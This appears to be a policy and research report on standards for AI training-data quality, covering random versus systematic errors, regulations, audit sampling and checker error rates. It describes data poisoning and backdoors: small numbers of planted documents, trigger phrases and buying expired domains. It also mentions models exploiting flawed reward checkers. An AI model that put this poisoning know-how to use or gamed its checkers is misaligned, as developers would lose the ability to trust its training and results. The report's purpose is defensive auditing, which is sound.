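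Shrinking a data set can have a large effect by itself. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, deleting 44% of the biographies at random raised accuracy from near zero to 40%, although none of the biographies was wrong. A useless quality filter that deleted the same number would have seemed very effective. A cleaning study therefore needs to compare its filter with random deletion of the same amount of data. Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them is better still, because it leaves the size and topics of the data set unchanged.

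Training settings can also hide the benefit of good data. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* examines why earlier studies found little benefit from saving the best data for last. Developers normally reduce the learning rate during training, so the examples saved for the end each change the model least.

The effect of cleaning can also depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* investigates this with more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on 23 data sets that differ in how the researchers removed duplicates, filtered the text or rewrote it. Training so many models takes a lot of compute, but a comparison at a single size cannot show whether an advantage will grow, shrink or disappear in a larger model.

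## What the evidence means for data quality standards

Existing rules and guidance call for accurate training data without specifying an acceptable error rate. Not setting a single number is reasonable, because the same error rate can be harmless in one data set and ruinous in another. But most of them also don't clearly distinguish random errors from systematic ones, even though the type of error often matters more than the overall rate.

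### What existing rules ask for

The main legal requirement is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for certain uses in employment, education or law enforcement. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training data to be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible, but sets no numerical limit. Lawmakers postponed these obligations in July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act, so Article 10 applies to a chatbot's alignment data only if the finished system counts as high-risk.

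Article 10 has separate provisions on biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. These cover some systematic errors but not, for example, an answer key that always rejects fractions. Developers may also meet the quality criteria across a combination of data sets rather than in each one. This makes sense for representativeness but is risky for errors, because mixing bad examples with good ones can produce a model that misbehaves only on prompts resembling the bad ones.

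A European standard on the quality of data sets, prEN 18284, should add technical detail. It was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which also lists a separate draft standard on bias. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the data quality standard is meant to include metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

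The international series ISO/IEC 5259 lets its users choose their own limits. The final draft of Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists characteristics such as accuracy, consistency and balance, but has no entry for errors that share a pattern. Organisations set quantitative or qualitative acceptance criteria that suit their use of the data. Part 3 covers data quality management and, according to ISO/IEC, does not define detailed methods or metrics.

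Guidance on deliberate poisoning is closer to the experimental evidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoors from attacks that degrade a model's general performance. It notes that attackers may need to flip a large percentage of the labels to degrade general performance, and that ordinary performance tests usually reveal the damage. Filters are less effective against stealthy attacks. NIST's discussion of poisoning sets no numerical limit either.

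*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, comes closest to separating the two kinds of error. It defines statistical bias as a systematic distortion, in contrast to random error, which "balances out on the average". But it sets no limit for either, and it describes filtering the training data of large models as "a best-effort endeavor".

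It advises developers to add clean data so that a small number of poisoned examples are outnumbered and the model "forgets" them, but this advice fits poorly with later evidence. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor however much clean data there was, so a low percentage of poisoned data does not guarantee safety. Further training on clean data did weaken some backdoors.

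### What developers have published

Some AI developers have described how they checked their alignment data. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the annotators who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reports that the company collected about 27,500 demonstrations and manually checked a set of 180, comparing the human answers with the model's.

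Neither figure is an error rate. If every disagreement came from an independent mistake, 73% agreement would mean each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time. Both papers are also several years old, and developers' methods have since changed.

### What inspection can establish

If a share p of the examples in a large data set are wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen examples are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen examples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Halving that limit roughly doubles the number of examples the auditor must check.

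| Error rate to rule out | Random examples that must all be clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

This test also fails many good data sets. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 examples has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. The auditor could instead inspect about 775 examples and allow up to three errors, which gives the same assurance and raises this data set's chance of passing from 22% to 46%.

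The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean examples rule out only error rates above 2%. If they share the annotators' misconceptions, they may find no errors. A sample of 300 from the whole data set also reveals little about small parts of it, because it will contain only about three examples of a format that makes up 1% of the data. Checking 300 examples from each of 50 formats would mean reading 15,000.

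Random inspection is an impractical way to find planted documents. If there were 250 among 100 million, reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognised it when they saw it. At five minutes each, that is about 50 years of full-time work for one person. If the planted document revealed a trigger phrase, a computer could then search for the rest. Otherwise, reviewers would have to read about 60 million documents to reduce the expected number of planted ones from 250 to 100.

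Automatic detection has limits too. NIST cites research showing that no one can distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack.

### A maximum error rate

The simplest requirement would be a maximum error rate, which auditors can easily check and which gives annotators a clear target. It suits random errors best. Plesner and colleagues found little loss when they reversed the rewards of up to 15% of answer groups, and Gao and colleagues found that harm grew gradually as the share of wrong preference labels rose to 30%. But Swaroop's small networks, trained on little data, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy when 5% of their labels were wrong.

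A limit of around 5% for random errors is therefore defensible where data are plentiful. None of these studies found a threshold at 5%, so the limit would reflect a judgement about how much lost performance is acceptable.

Many existing data sets would fail a standard that allowed only a small share of inconsistent data. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. In a sample of questions paired with database queries, 62% had annotation errors. For preference labels, the limit might be impossible to verify, because reviewers often disagree about which answer is better.

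A bigger objection is that a maximum error rate treats all errors alike. A data set with 4% random errors would meet a 5% limit, and so would one in which 4% of the examples wrongly taught the model to accept any answer containing a certain word. Developers could also meet the limit by deleting the questions where mistakes are most common, which are often the hard ones.

### Separate limits for shared errors

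A standard could limit the error rate within every recognisable group of examples, such as those with the same annotator, source, topic or format, instead of the average across the whole dataset. This would catch errors that would not show up in the average, such as poisoned documents that share a trigger.

To apply such a limit, auditors would collect errors and look for what they have in common. Suppose 20 annotators each labelled an equal share of the data, and an audit of 1,000 examples finds 20 errors. If the errors were random, there would be only about a 5% chance that at least one annotator made five or more. Five errors by one person would therefore justify checking more of that person's work.

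Checking for errors within groups works less well when nobody knows which groups to examine. Among thousands of possible keywords, some will coincide with several errors by chance, so auditors would need to confirm each suspicion on fresh examples. They could also miss a pattern that depends on two features together. No limit on errors would catch the problem that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3, because the roughly 250 answers that taught the model to reject true claims were correct.

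### Control of sources

Since auditors cannot find a few hundred planted documents by sampling, controlling where data come from may be more practical. The NSA recommends that developers record the origin of their data and cryptographically sign the original version, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision. The advice explicitly covers data for alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

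Some data sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys expired domains on such a list can replace their content. The NSA reports that effective poisoning can cost as little as $60. If the publisher attaches a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the content), anyone who downloads the data can detect the change.

However, a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the data since someone signed them. An honest annotator can sign data that reflect a misconception, though the signature would still help auditors trace the error to that person and find others they made. The certificates NSA recommends are similarly limited, because they attest only that the data contain no *known* compromised material.

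Strict quality control can also make data less varied. NSA suggests trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This removes independent errors but keeps widely copied ones. It also discards correct information that appears in only one place.

### Tests in the format of the training data

Conditional misalignment is a strong argument for testing models with prompts that resemble the suspect data. These tests take little compute compared with training, and they can reveal harm that standard questions miss.

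It is difficult to know which data are suspect. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring tests that match the format and subject of every fine-tuning data set, including those that developers believe to be clean. The number of tests would grow with the number of data sets, and faster if developers also tested combinations of cues. The tests would probably still miss a rare trigger inside an otherwise ordinary data set, so a good result would not prove that the model is safe.

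### Trial runs with added errors

Developers could deliberately add errors to their training data to measure how the error rate affects learning in their own model and task, instead of borrowing a threshold from a different experiment. They would need to vary the kind of error and the size of the data set as well as the error rate, and repeat each run. Testing five error rates, two kinds of error and two data set sizes, with five runs of each combination, would take 100 training runs.

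Most developers could afford this only with small models, and larger ones may respond differently, as they did to random tokens and rare facts.

Errors already in the data can also hide the effect of errors that a developer adds as a test. The first 0.5% of poisoned pairs damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model more than the next 3.5% did. If damage followed that pattern, a developer whose data already contained 1% of similar errors might add more, see little change and conclude that errors are harmless. Starting from a small, carefully verified data set would avoid this, but the test would still cover only the kinds of error that the developer thought to add.

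### Reporting both kinds of checker error

For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report a checker's false positive and false negative rates, or J with a confidence interval. They want these measured on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. A single audit on a fixed set of answers can miss errors that become common only as the model changes.

Reporting both rates is better than reporting J alone, because two checkers with the same J can have different effects. Suppose auditors test a checker on 300 right and 300 wrong answers, and it misjudges 10% of each. J is then 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Testing takes more work as the model improves. If 95% of the model's answers are right, auditors need about 6,000 answers to get 300 wrong ones, and they have to identify the wrong ones without relying on the checker.

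Error rates also don't show whether a model can exploit the errors. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend trying to fool checkers that are themselves models, and reporting a trusted measure of performance alongside the training reward. If the reward rises while the trusted measure falls, the model is probably exploiting the checker. They designed this protocol to make research papers comparable, so a mandatory standard would also have to specify what a developer should do about a bad result.

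### The cost of cleaning

Repairs can be cheap when a few items cause most of the errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In another, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

Running a better checker throughout training slows training. Using a small language model to recheck rejected answers improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step take 6% longer. A different combination of program and model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

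Cleaning can also remove the most useful examples. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a developer used it to filter equal numbers of correct answers from each group, the cleaned data would contain almost twice as many answers to easy problems as to hard ones. The error rate might fall while the model lost much of what it needed to learn. A standard could guard against this by requiring developers to inspect a random sample of the examples they remove and report how difficult those examples were.

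### Contradictions in written guidelines

Annotators can follow their guidelines and still produce contradictory examples. Suppose the guidelines tell them to respect users' choices and to protect users' health, and a user asks for a ten-day fasting plan. One annotator writes the plan and another refuses. An auditor who checks each answer against the guidelines may find no error in either.

Developers also use written principles, often called model specifications, to train and evaluate models directly. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement was a good predictor of problems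 in the specifications, including direct contradictions and ambiguous principles.

The study tested finished models, so it does not show how much harm the contradictions did in training. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things. Still, the study suggests requiring developers to test guidelines for conflicts before annotators use them. Developers could give the same difficult cases to several annotators or models, investigate any disagreements, and state which principle takes priority.

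Testing every conflict is impractical because fifty principles form 1,225 pairs, and each pair can conflict in many ways. A rule that settles one conflict may create another, and some disagreements reflect differences in values that the developer may not want to settle. In those cases, training the model to explain the disagreement or ask the user may be better than rewarding one side at random.

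### What theory would have to provide

Better theory could replace some of this testing. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether a few measurable quantities could predict if a training run will recover from corrupted data or diverge. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this question. The attention scores that Zhang, Garg and colleagues used to distinguish noisy data from an excessive learning rate are a small step in this direction, but they diagnose one kind of collapse and do not predict a safe error rate.

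Another problem in the agenda is finding the smallest set of training examples that a developer would need to remove to suppress a particular harmful capability. A reliable method would let auditors search for influential examples instead of reading random ones. The agenda also includes the question of whether models go through sharp transitions when developers train them with methods for supervising answers that people cannot easily judge. If they do, a trial that stops just before the transition could falsely reassure developers.

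Some behaviours may appear only when a model trains on two kinds of data together. UK AISI asks how large these effects can be and how they depend on the proportions of the mixture, the order of training and the size of the model. If such behaviours are common, inspectors who certify data sets one at a time will miss them.
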